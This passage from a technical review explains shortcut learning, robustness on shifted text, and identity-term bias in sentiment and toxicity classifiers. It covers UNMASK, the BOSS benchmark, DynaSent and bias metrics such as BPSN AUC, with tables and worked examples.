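Tomihari and Sato ran the closest test for sentiment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, on 13 text datasets. They used four of these, all sentiment datasets that included product reviews, tweets and film reviews, to test performance on shifted text. The two-stage method changed the features less than standard fine-tuning did and was more accurate on both familiar and shifted text.

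They found a second reason why it works. Training the classification layer alone makes its weights much larger. On one small dataset, their overall size rose from 0.78 to 31, whereas standard fine-tuning left it at 0.78. In the researchers' analysis, the change in the features grows in proportion to these weights, but the resulting change in the scores grows with the square of the weights. When the weights are large, a small change in the features is therefore enough to correct the scores. Large weights can make a model overconfident, but they largely corrected this afterwards by rescaling the scores.

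None of the 13 datasets was about toxicity, so it is unclear how much feature distortion harms toxicity classifiers. The two-stage method also wouldn't remove the shortcut in our invented example. If the first stage uses the same skewed comments, the classification layer learns that "gay" predicts toxicity before the encoder has changed.

### Testing whether a model relies on a pattern

Finding a correlation in the training data doesn't establish that the model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI. When the first sentence contains a word like "there" or "is" and the second contains "no" or "none", the pair is much more likely to be a contradiction. BERT relied on this pattern, but RoBERTa, which had learned from the same data, did not. When the researchers removed the pattern from sentence pairs without changing their logical relation, BERT's probability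 for "contradiction" fell by about 7 percentage points on average, while RoBERTa's hardly changed.

The UNMASK procedure automatically finds such patterns and tests whether a classifier depends on them. It first shows GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, batches of training examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns, such as "contains at least one of these religious words", and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For CivilComments this produced 1,695 candidates, and 223 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code.

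For each pattern, the procedure then computes the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In our invented example, the odds ratio for "gay" and "toxic" is about 14, which is *e* raised to the power of the weight *w*. To pass, a pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 that is statistically significant after correction for the number of patterns tested. The result must also replicate on a separate part of the data. The researchers kept the ten highest-ranking patterns.

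They then looked at the model. If it relies on a pattern, it should choose the associated label too often for texts where the pattern is present but the label is wrong, such as harmless comments with religious words in them. All ten CivilComments patterns passed this check too. But those comments might differ from others in some further way that misleads the model, so the decisive step is an edit. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The measure of reliance is the average change in the model's probability for the associated label:

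$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

The procedure counts a pattern as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The edits seem reasonably good, since a human reviewer read 50 of the accepted edits to CivilComments and judged that 49 had preserved the label.

### What UNMASK found on CivilComments

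Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points, for seven of them.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Words for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Words about racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
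| Religious words | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections and exclamations | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the ten patterns contain identity terms. Together they cover six of the eight identities that CivilComments tracks, all but "male" and "female", even though the procedure had no list of identities.

The effects in the table are upper limits on what each pattern does individually, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment together. A comment containing both "gay" and "idiot" would lose both words, and the whole drop would count towards each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test on BERT, removing one pattern and keeping the others. All ten patterns except interjections still passed, which is better evidence that identity terms matter in their own right.

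The average also can't fall by 49 points unless it was at least 49% before the edits, so the edited comments must include many that the model had scored as probably toxic. The test shows that the model's scores depend on identity terms, but it doesn't measure how often the model flags harmless comments that mention a group.

Derogatory words had the largest effect, but it is debatable whether they are a shortcut. When a comment calls someone an idiot, the insult is usually what makes it toxic. The edits were supposed to remove such words while keeping the comments toxic, and a rewrite such as "You clearly know nothing about this" may still count as toxic. But fewer raters would probably call it toxic, so a good model should give it a lower score too. The yes-or-no label doesn't show this difference, and some of the 67-point drop may be justified.

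The researchers also used the patterns to repair the classifiers. For each pattern, they sorted the training comments into four groups, by whether the pattern was present and whether the comment was toxic, and drew the same number from each. They then retrained only the classification layer on this balanced selection. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with BERT by the same kind of retraining, but it needed people to label which identities each comment mentioned.

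Since the encoder did not change, it must already have held information that helps separate toxic from harmless mentions of a group, and the original classification layer used that information poorly. This is what we would expect from Chen and colleagues' work, and it suggests that much of the shortcut lies in how the model weighs its features, and less in what it can detect.

Finding better patterns accounted for part of the improvement. A simpler search, which ranked single words by how strongly they predict toxicity, produced ten insults and no identity terms. Retraining with those words gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, or 68.2% when the words also had to pass UNMASK's statistical tests. The editing step contributed less. Using the nine patterns that passed the strict test gave 71.8%, and using all ten gave 70.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

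The advantage also depended on the training method. With another method, which pairs the classifier with a simple model that sees only the patterns, the single-word list did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. Compared with the average of the simpler searches, UNMASK's patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones. Suppressing the link between identity and toxicity made the classifier flag fewer harmless comments but miss more of the abuse directed at the same groups.

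### The null result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on two sets of film reviews: SST-2, which is mostly single sentences, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews. In each, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, and nearly all were lists of words that express an opinion. IMDb reviews with words like "stupid", "crap" or "terrible" had 6.7 times the odds of being negative. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb occurred in enough reviews for the editing test. BERT relied on none of them by UNMASK's standard, which requires a change in probability of at least 3 points. The average change was about 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDb.

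The researchers had expected this because they consider words like "superb" part of how people express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect, not shortcuts. Their view is reasonable but doesn't fully explain the result. "Idiot" expresses toxicity in much the same way, and removing derogatory words had the largest effect of any pattern on CivilComments. A more likely explanation for the difference is that one can replace "superb" with an equally positive phrase, whereas it is hard to remove an insult without making a comment milder. Long reviews also contain plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion.

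The null result does show that BERT's predictions for these reviews don't depend on a few particular words. They stay nearly the same when a review expresses the same opinion in another way. That counts against the idea that a fine-tuned sentiment classifier is little more than a list of positive and negative words.

Despite that result, the model may still use such words. In a separate experiment, the researchers erased the directions associated with the eight IMDb patterns from BERT's internal representations, and accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The model clearly depends on something these words have in common, even though it can do without any one list of them.

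The result also does not show that sentiment classifiers have no shortcuts. All the patterns that reached the editing test concerned sentiment words, so the test did not check whether the classifier relied on a director's name, a genre or the length of a review. UNMASK finds only patterns that can be written as a true-or-false test in code, which leaves out subtler patterns in topic and style. The sentiment experiment used only one model, BERT, and one training run.

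The edited texts were film reviews, like the training data, so the test couldn't reveal words that mislead the model on other kinds of text, as "unpredictable" might in a review of brakes. Ravuru and Srivastava still tried the repair on the IMDb classifier, retraining its classification layer to rely less on the eight patterns. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on SST-2, but fell from 91.4% to 90.7% on Yelp reviews and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets.

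A better test for shortcuts in sentiment would use a feature unrelated to the writer's opinion. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes ActorCorr, a dataset built for this purpose. Software finds the actors' names in IMDb reviews and replaces them with gaps. Researchers can then fill the gaps with actors of their choice, which lets them control how often a name appears in positive or negative reviews. If a classifier trained on these reviews changes its prediction when only the name changes, it has learned a shortcut.

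## Accuracy lost on text from new sources

In 2023, a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on Amazon reviews correctly labelled about 91% of held-out Amazon reviews and about 93% of IMDb film reviews. Its accuracy on tweets was 50%, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among its three labels. The loss on new text can therefore range from nothing to nearly half the accuracy, depending on the source.

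These scores come from BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five language tasks, including sentiment and toxicity. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* because they thought many earlier tests were too easy to reveal much.

### How BOSS chose its datasets

IMDb and SST both contain film reviews, which differ mainly in length. Yet earlier robustness tests, including the benchmark in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), treated one as new text for a model trained on the other.

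Yuan and colleagues measured how alike two datasets are with SimCSE, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They averaged the lists over each dataset and compared the averages μ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = 100 \cdot \frac{\mu_A \cdot \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A \rVert \, \lVert \mu_B \rVert}$$

IMDb and SST scored 84.62 out of 100. A good result on such a pair is weak evidence of how a classifier would handle tweets.

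For training, BOSS uses a large collection of Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. The researchers cut the biggest categories to 20,000 reviews each so they would not dominate the rest. They kept only reviews with one, three or five stars, labeled them negative, neutral and positive, and drew 10,000 of each for training.

They then looked for test datasets from other sources, with at most one from each kind of source. They preferred datasets with low similarity to the training data and dropped those on which the trained model still did well. For sentiment, this left SST, DynaSent (a collection of difficult sentences), and a set of tweets from the SemEval competition.

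Because of that last step, BOSS contains hard cases by design, so its average drop in accuracy is larger than one should expect on a new source picked at random. Its final tests do not include IMDb, on which the Amazon model lost no accuracy.

### From Amazon reviews to tweets and DynaSent

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two fine-tuned classifiers and one general language model on the four sentiment datasets. T5-3B is the three-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was not fine-tuned for the task. Its prompt contained an instruction, with or without a few labelled Amazon reviews.

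| Model, 2023 | Amazon | SST | Tweets | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.6 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 85.6 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, with Amazon examples | 87.8 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 77.2 |

The smaller T5 lost 16 points on SST, 41 on tweets and 44 on DynaSent. Using the larger T5 recovered about four points on DynaSent and almost nothing elsewhere.

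Part of the loss probably comes from the neutral label. A three-star Amazon review usually mixes praise with complaints, whereas a neutral tweet may simply announce when a match starts. This difference in what "neutral" means is a shift in P(y | x), and a model that has learned the first meaning perfectly can still mislabel neutral tweets. IMDb has no neutral reviews, which must help to explain the 93%. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT classifier, which had learned only "positive" and "negative" from IMDb, labeled 79.0% of tweets correctly. The comparison is loose because the models and tweets differ, but it suggests that two-label classification carries over to tweets far better than three-label classification.

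The Amazon test is also easier than it might look, because Yuan and colleagues dropped reviews with two or four stars, which removed many borderline cases. They also removed the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences from SST, but they did not filter the tweets or DynaSent in this way.

### Sentences chosen to be difficult

DynaSent is a dataset of sentences meant to make sentiment classifiers fail, collected in two rounds. The first round drew naturally hard sentences from existing reviews. In the second, people wrote new sentences while interacting with a model, trying to make it give the wrong answer.

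Beno (2025) gives examples in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*. "Johnny was a talker and liked to have fun" counts as positive, although it doesn't judge a business. In another first-round sentence, a customer reports that a garage called repairing a wheel rim "impossible" and wanted to replace it. Only a reader who knows how people feel about such advice can tell that this is negative. A second-round sentence describes two drinks as a long-standing part of Hong Kong's culture and then adds "It is so bad."

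A low score on DynaSent therefore partly reflects how its creators chose the sentences. To find out how much of the 44-point loss comes from difficulty, we need a model trained on DynaSent itself. Beno fine-tuned ELECTRA Large, an encoder similar to BERT, on about 102,000 sentences, 92% of them from DynaSent and the rest from SST. Its F1, averaged over the three labels, was 86.2 on the first round and 77.3 on the second. The Amazon-trained T5 had an accuracy of 47.4% on the two rounds together.

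The subtraction is only approximate, because Beno's model and measure were different and the training set was more than three times as large. But even on the harder round, the gap is about 30 points. Most of what T5 lost on DynaSent seems to be a target drop, caused by training on the wrong text, with a smaller part coming from the difficulty of the sentences.

The results for gpt-3.5-turbo support the same conclusion, since it reached 74.5% without any fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues warn that general language models may have seen the test datasets during pretraining, which could inflate such scores. The fine-tuned T5 was still three to five points ahead on Amazon reviews, so fine-tuning kept its usual advantage only on text like the training data.

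By 2025, newer models had passed the earlier scores on DynaSent. Given only an instruction, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 81.0 on the first round and 80.1 on the second. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 89.7 and 87.0 after fine-tuning on Beno's mixture. The fine-tuned scores are in-distribution, so they show that the sentences are learnable but don't measure accuracy on text from new sources.

SST scores are harder to compare across years because researchers prepare the dataset differently. Beno's fine-tuned ELECTRA Large scored 71.8 and GPT-4o scored 72.1, both below the 75.2% of the 2023 classifier, which had never trained on SST. This is probably because Beno merged the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences into "positive" and "negative", whereas Yuan and colleagues left them out.

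Style accounts for some of the loss on BOSS. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite the shifted texts to resemble the training data, then combined BERT's predictions for the different versions. Accuracy on the three shifted sentiment tests rose by an average of 5.12 points, with no change to BERT. The gain is small compared with losses of 40 points, though rewriting can't fix a mismatch in what "neutral" means.

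The more recent *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tested transfer in the other direction. It trained small classifiers on SST-2 or on tweets to correct the predictions of Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, then applied the corrections unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. One version used only Qwen's margin, which reflects how strongly it favors one label over the other. A second version also used measurements of emotion-related activity inside the model, and it was 0.52 to 1.77 points more accurate than uncorrected Qwen in all four settings.

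The emotion measurements transferred unreliably. They added 1.58 points over the margin alone for the smaller of two Qwen models trained on SST-2, but only 0.04 for the larger. With tweets as the training source, the changes were 0.52 and −0.30. There was little room to improve the ranking of reviews because the larger model already had an AUC of 0.989 on this two-label test without correction.

### From news comments to implicit hate

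For toxicity, BOSS trains on CivilComments and counts a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. Besides the three shifted tests that Yuan and colleagues kept, they tried four others and rejected them. This makes it possible to compare the chosen tests with the rest:

| Test dataset | Similarity to CivilComments | Accuracy (%) | Kept in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil, altered news comments | 95.2 | 57.5 | yes |
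| AbuseAnalyzer, posts from Gab | 79.6 | 74.4 | no |
| OLID, tweets | 76.2 | 85.0 | no |
| Implicit Hate, tweets | 69.1 | 63.8 | yes |
| Hate Speech, Stormfront posts | 66.9 | 80.4 | no |
| ToxiGen, machine-written statements | 62.1 | 68.8 | yes |
| HSOL, tweets | 51.0 | 76.0 | no |

Accuracy was 87.2% on held-out CivilComments, and the loss on other datasets ranged from two points on OLID to 30 on AdvCivil. Similarity to CivilComments did not predict the loss well. The model did better on HSOL, the least similar dataset, than on AbuseAnalyzer, the most similar after AdvCivil. Researchers had collected HSOL by searching for toxic words and phrases, and insults are recognisable in almost any setting.

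Implicit Hate contains much less of this open abuse. *When to Invoke* (2026), which still uses the dataset as a benchmark, describes it as 22,056 tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. Of these, 6,346 express hate indirectly, and each has a note explaining the implied meaning. ToxiGen has about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, all written by a language model. Classifiers make some of their errors on both datasets because their training data lacked similar examples. *ToxiGen* (2022) reports that further training on the ToxiGen dataset improved two existing classifiers on three sets of human-written text, including Implicit Hate.

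The exact size of the losses is uncertain. The first version of the BOSS paper, from June 2023, prints two sets of results for what it presents as the same fine-tuned classifier:

| Printed results (%) | CivilComments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of training methods | 87.15 | 57.47 | 63.77 | 68.83 |
| Comparison with language models | 88.63 | 50.67 | 62.29 | 65.74 |

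On either set, the three shifted tests cost between 18 and 38 points.

Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here because the datasets contain very different shares of toxic text. For example, Yuan and colleagues tested two language models without fine-tuning. T0-3B scored 10.6% on CivilComments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, which had a few labelled comments in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two scores on each dataset add up to roughly 100%, as they would if T0-3B classified nearly everything as toxic and LLaMA-7B nearly nothing.

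If so, about 10% of the CivilComments test is toxic, compared with about 80% of AdvCivil and nearly 40% of Implicit Hate. A program that never flagged anything would then score about 90% on CivilComments, slightly more than the fine-tuned classifier, and about 62% on Implicit Hate, almost the same as the classifier's 63.8%. That makes the 63.8% a worse result than it appears beside the 57.5% on AdvCivil, although the classifier may still have given hateful tweets higher scores than harmless ones.

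The same caution applies to the language models' toxicity scores. Given only an instruction, gpt-3.5-turbo scored well above the fine-tuned classifier on AdvCivil (80.6%) and ToxiGen (72.8%), but well below it on CivilComments (76.1%) and Implicit Hate (52.7%). A model that flags text as toxic more readily would show this pattern on AdvCivil, CivilComments and Implicit Hate even if it were no better at telling toxic from harmless text.

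### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out text from the training source. This is sensible if the same model also does best on other text. To test whether it does, Yuan and colleagues produced models of varying quality by using small, base and large versions of T5, changing the amount of training data and the number of trainable weights, and saving models at various points during training. They plotted each model's accuracy on text from the training source against its accuracy on each test set from a new source.

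For sentiment, higher accuracy on Amazon reviews went with higher accuracy on all three shifted tests. The results fell along two straight lines. The flatter line, mostly from the smallest T5, began at an Amazon accuracy of around 60%. The steeper line, from the two larger versions, began at around 85%, and along it each extra percentage point on Amazon came with a larger gain on the shifted tests. The researchers removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, so the pattern may look tidier than the data warrants.

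Accuracy on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen also rose with accuracy on CivilComments, but only slowly. Weak models did better on these two datasets than on CivilComments. As training went on, accuracy on CivilComments overtook accuracy on the other two, so the gap seen in a finished classifier opened up even while its performance on new text was improving.

AdvCivil was the exception, because accuracy on it fell as accuracy on CivilComments rose. It consists of 823 comments that the researchers altered to mislead a classifier. Three human checkers removed any that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models reach higher accuracy on CivilComments partly by relying more on shortcuts. The alterations preserve a comment's meaning but break those shortcuts, so accuracy drops furthest for the models that rely on them most.

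This is plausible, given how strongly fine-tuned classifiers rely on particular words in CivilComments. But the different shares of toxic text could produce the same pattern without any shortcut. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones in both datasets. With 10% toxic comments in one test and 80% in the other, its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 87\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 66\%$$

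If further training makes the model more cautious about flagging comments, so that it flags 45% of toxic ones and 5% of harmless ones, its accuracy rises three points to 90% on CivilComments and falls eleven points to 55% on AdvCivil. The two sets of published results differ in the same direction, with accuracy 1.5 points higher on CivilComments and 6.8 points lower on AdvCivil. Separate false positive and false negative rates for each model would show which explanation matters more.

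### Training methods that promised robustness

Yuan and colleagues also tested five training methods that other researchers had proposed for making models more robust. EDA adds copies of the training texts with some words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted. FreeLB slightly alters the numbers that represent each word, in whichever direction raises the loss, and trains the model on the altered versions. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model handles badly. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower value, which discourages extreme confidence. The ensemble method trains the classifier together with a second model meant to learn the shortcuts instead.

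| Training method | Amazon | SST | Tweets | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.9 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| EDA | 91.7 | 75.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| FreeLB | 91.4 | 76.7 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Focal loss | 91.0 | 76.8 | 50.1 | 46.2 |
| Label smoothing | 90.2 | 76.2 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| Ensemble | 50.7 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 41.8 |

No method improved results on all three shifted tests. The ensemble made the largest gain, five points on tweets, but lost 40 points on Amazon reviews. The other gains were below two points, while losses reached 44 points.

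On toxicity, FreeLB raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6% but lowered it by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three datasets. A classifier that simply flagged more comments could produce much the same result. The paper's four toxicity scores for EDA are identical to those for standard training, to the second decimal, so the EDA scores are probably a mistake.

### Some reviewers fare much worse than others

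A new source can also be a new writer. In Amazon-WILDS, the product review part of the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings of one to five stars from the text of reviews, then tested it on reviews by different people. Its average accuracy was 71.9%, but it was only 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model was more accurate for about 90% of the other reviewers.

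Some spread is inevitable because each reviewer supplies only a limited number of reviews. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, a reviewer with 75 test reviews would have an expected accuracy of 71.9% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.719 \times 0.281}{75}} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}$$

If accuracy varied between people only by chance and followed a bell curve, the 10th percentile would be 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at about 65%. Koh and colleagues give 65.4% for chance variation alone. The actual 10th percentile is almost 12 points lower, so the model is truly worse for some people than for others. If the true accuracies also follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 13 points, two and a half times the standard deviation from chance.

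Differences in how reviewers use stars probably explain part of the accuracy loss. One person gives five stars to anything that arrives intact, while another gives four to a favourite novel. If their reviews are worded similarly, a model cannot predict both ratings correctly without knowing who wrote each one. A company that sorts complaints by predicted rating would therefore consistently misjudge some customers.

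### Change over time

Language also changes after a classifier is trained, but the measured effect on product reviews has been small. Koh and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy when they trained classifiers on older Amazon and Yelp reviews and tested them on newer ones. Customers still use phrases like "excellent" and "a waste of money", even though the products change quickly.

Toxicity classifiers can lose more accuracy because abuse changes with events. The tweets Waseem and Hovy collected, for example, reflect arguments that were current at the time, and later abuse has other targets and uses other words.

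The datasets change over time too. Almost 12% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets were missing from the copy that Arango and colleagues retrieved. If platforms and users delete hateful tweets more often than harmless ones, the remaining data is also milder, and later scores on the dataset are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

Yuan and colleagues point out that general language models are pretrained on so much public text that only material written after pretraining ended is certain to be new to them. Tests that date from before a model's pretraining may partly measure what it has memorized.

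### One shifted test may not predict another

Many robustness studies test each task on a single dataset that differs from the training data, and treat a good score on it as evidence that a model copes with new text in general. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how two sentences are logically related. The training data were small samples from MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI. During training they repeatedly tested each model on text like the training data and on seven other datasets.

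Scores on different tests usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted the score on each shifted test *d* from the in-distribution score at the same moment *t*, and kept only the difference:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\!\left(s_t^{\text{in}}\right)$$

Here *s* is a score and *f* is the fitted prediction. A positive *e* means the model does better on that test than predicted from its in-distribution score. The researchers then checked whether the values of *e* rose and fell together for each pair of tests.

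They found that two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and that neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the correlation more reliable. Every model did poorly on at least one test. The 30-billion-parameter OPT, trained on SNLI, had an average accuracy of 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of tricky sentence pairs where guessing gives 50%.

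The study covers only one task, and its models were trained on at most 128 examples, far fewer than most sentiment classifiers use, so it can't settle the matter for sentiment. But the BOSS results contain similar reversals. FreeLB appears to help on SST and hurt on tweets, and someone who tested only on tweets would choose the ensemble, which does worst on everything else. In-distribution accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing between sentiment models, since it rose together with accuracy on all three shifted tests, but it didn't show that accuracy would fall 16 points on one of those tests and 44 on another.

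The most direct way to measure the loss of accuracy is to label a sample of the text that the classifier will have to handle. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) applies a RoBERTa sentiment model developed for tweets to app store reviews. The researchers acknowledge that app reviews can be much more formal than tweets, and they checked part of the output by hand. With 400 randomly chosen reviews and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about four points either way.

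## Harmless mentions of identity groups flagged as toxic

Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless comments that mention a group people often insult, even when the comments come from the same source as the training data. The best-known example is "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes early classifiers that gave such sentences very high toxicity scores. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, trained their classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design that picks up short runs of words.

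They suspected the training data and counted how often various identity terms occurred in it. The first two columns of figures are theirs.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
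| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column follows from the other two by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{P(\text{term} \mid \text{toxic}) \; P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{term})}$$

Here P(toxic) is 9.6%, the share of toxic comments in the researchers' held-out sample. The results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. About 640 comments contain "gay", and probably more than half are toxic, close to the 60% in our invented example.

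Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw had audited its raters' labels before users found that Perspective flagged harmless comments with identity terms. A second audit found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were labelled toxic and that the labels were correct, so better labelling would not have helped. The Wikipedia counts for "black" and "muslim" suggest a smaller share than "most", so either Perspective's training data was more skewed or the word is imprecise. In both accounts, the data had too few harmless comments with identity terms.

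### Sentences built from templates

An ordinary test set contains too few harmless mentions of identity groups to reveal the problem. Dixon and colleagues' held-out sample had 31,866 comments, and only about 70 of them would be harmless comments containing "gay". They therefore wrote sentence templates with a blank for the group and filled it with each of about 50 identity terms. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic, whichever group is named. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

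Since only the term differs, a classifier without the shortcut would make the same share of mistakes for every term. Dixon and colleagues measured how far it departs from this by adding up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall one:

$$\sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

They did the same with false negative rates.

To correct the skew, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected terms, enough to bring the toxic share of comments with each term down to the dataset's average. They balanced comments of different lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and their networks were sensitive to length. They didn't need to label the passages, since encyclopedia text is nearly always harmless. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained another set of networks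 with 4,620 passages chosen at random.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of false positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of false negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

With about 50 terms, the sums for one network could not exceed about 50, so these figures are presumably totals for all ten networks trained for each column. On that reading, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the remedy and by 10 or 11 after it. Adding 3.6% to the training data removed over a quarter of the unevenness, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. Random passages didn't help, so the gain came from the terms and not from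 having more text. But the researchers chose the new passages with the same list of terms that they used in the test, so the result is little evidence about groups missing from the list.

### Comparing scores across groups

The sum of differences depends on the chosen threshold. Dixon and colleagues also proposed a measure without one, but most of the same team later found that it changed with the share of toxic comments in each group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with several measures, three of them based on AUC. They differ in which of the compared comments name the group:

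- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both name the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't name the group with harmless ones that do.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that name the group with harmless ones that don't.

A low BPSN AUC means that harmless mentions of the group score as high as real abuse, which will produce false positives at many thresholds. A low BNSP AUC means that the classifier may miss abuse against the group. An invented set of six comments shows why the ordinary AUC can still look good.

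| Comment | Names gay people | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a complete idiot" | no | toxic | 0.95 |
| "Gay people are disgusting" | yes | toxic | 0.90 |
| "My brother is gay and lives in Leeds" | yes | harmless | 0.70 |
| "Nobody cares what a moron like you thinks" | no | toxic | 0.60 |
| "I'd vote against the new car park" | no | harmless | 0.10 |
| "The library opens at nine" | no | harmless | 0.05 |

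Three toxic and three harmless comments make nine pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in all but one, where the "moron" comment scores below the one about the brother. The overall AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. BPSN AUC uses only the two pairs that compare the "idiot" and "moron" comments with the one about the brother. Only one of these is ranked correctly, so BPSN AUC is 0.5, which is chance level. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. Any threshold low enough to flag the "moron" comment will also flag the one about the brother.

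In real data the problem is even easier to miss. Suppose that a share *a* of toxic comments and a share *b* of harmless ones name the group. The overall AUC is then a weighted average, in which "background AUC" refers to pairs where neither comment names the group:

$$\text{AUC} = ab \cdot \text{Subgroup} + (1-a)\,b \cdot \text{BPSN} + a(1-b) \cdot \text{BNSP} + (1-a)(1-b) \cdot \text{Background}$$

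For "gay" in the Wikipedia data, *a* is 3% and *b* is about 0.23%, so BPSN AUC has a weight of roughly 0.0023 in the overall AUC. Even if BPSN AUC fell from 1 to 0.5, the overall AUC would drop by about 0.001.

Koh and colleagues object to separate AUCs because they assume a site could set a different threshold for each identity. This objection applies to subgroup AUC but not to BPSN and BNSP AUC, because those compare comments about the group with all other comments.

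Borkan and colleagues used template sentences to test the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model and a later version, whose developers had added harmless examples to its training data, as Dixon and colleagues recommended. The last two columns below show another measure from Borkan and colleagues, the average equality gap, converted here into a probability.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Chance of outscoring a harmless sentence with another term, first version | The same, later version |
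|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
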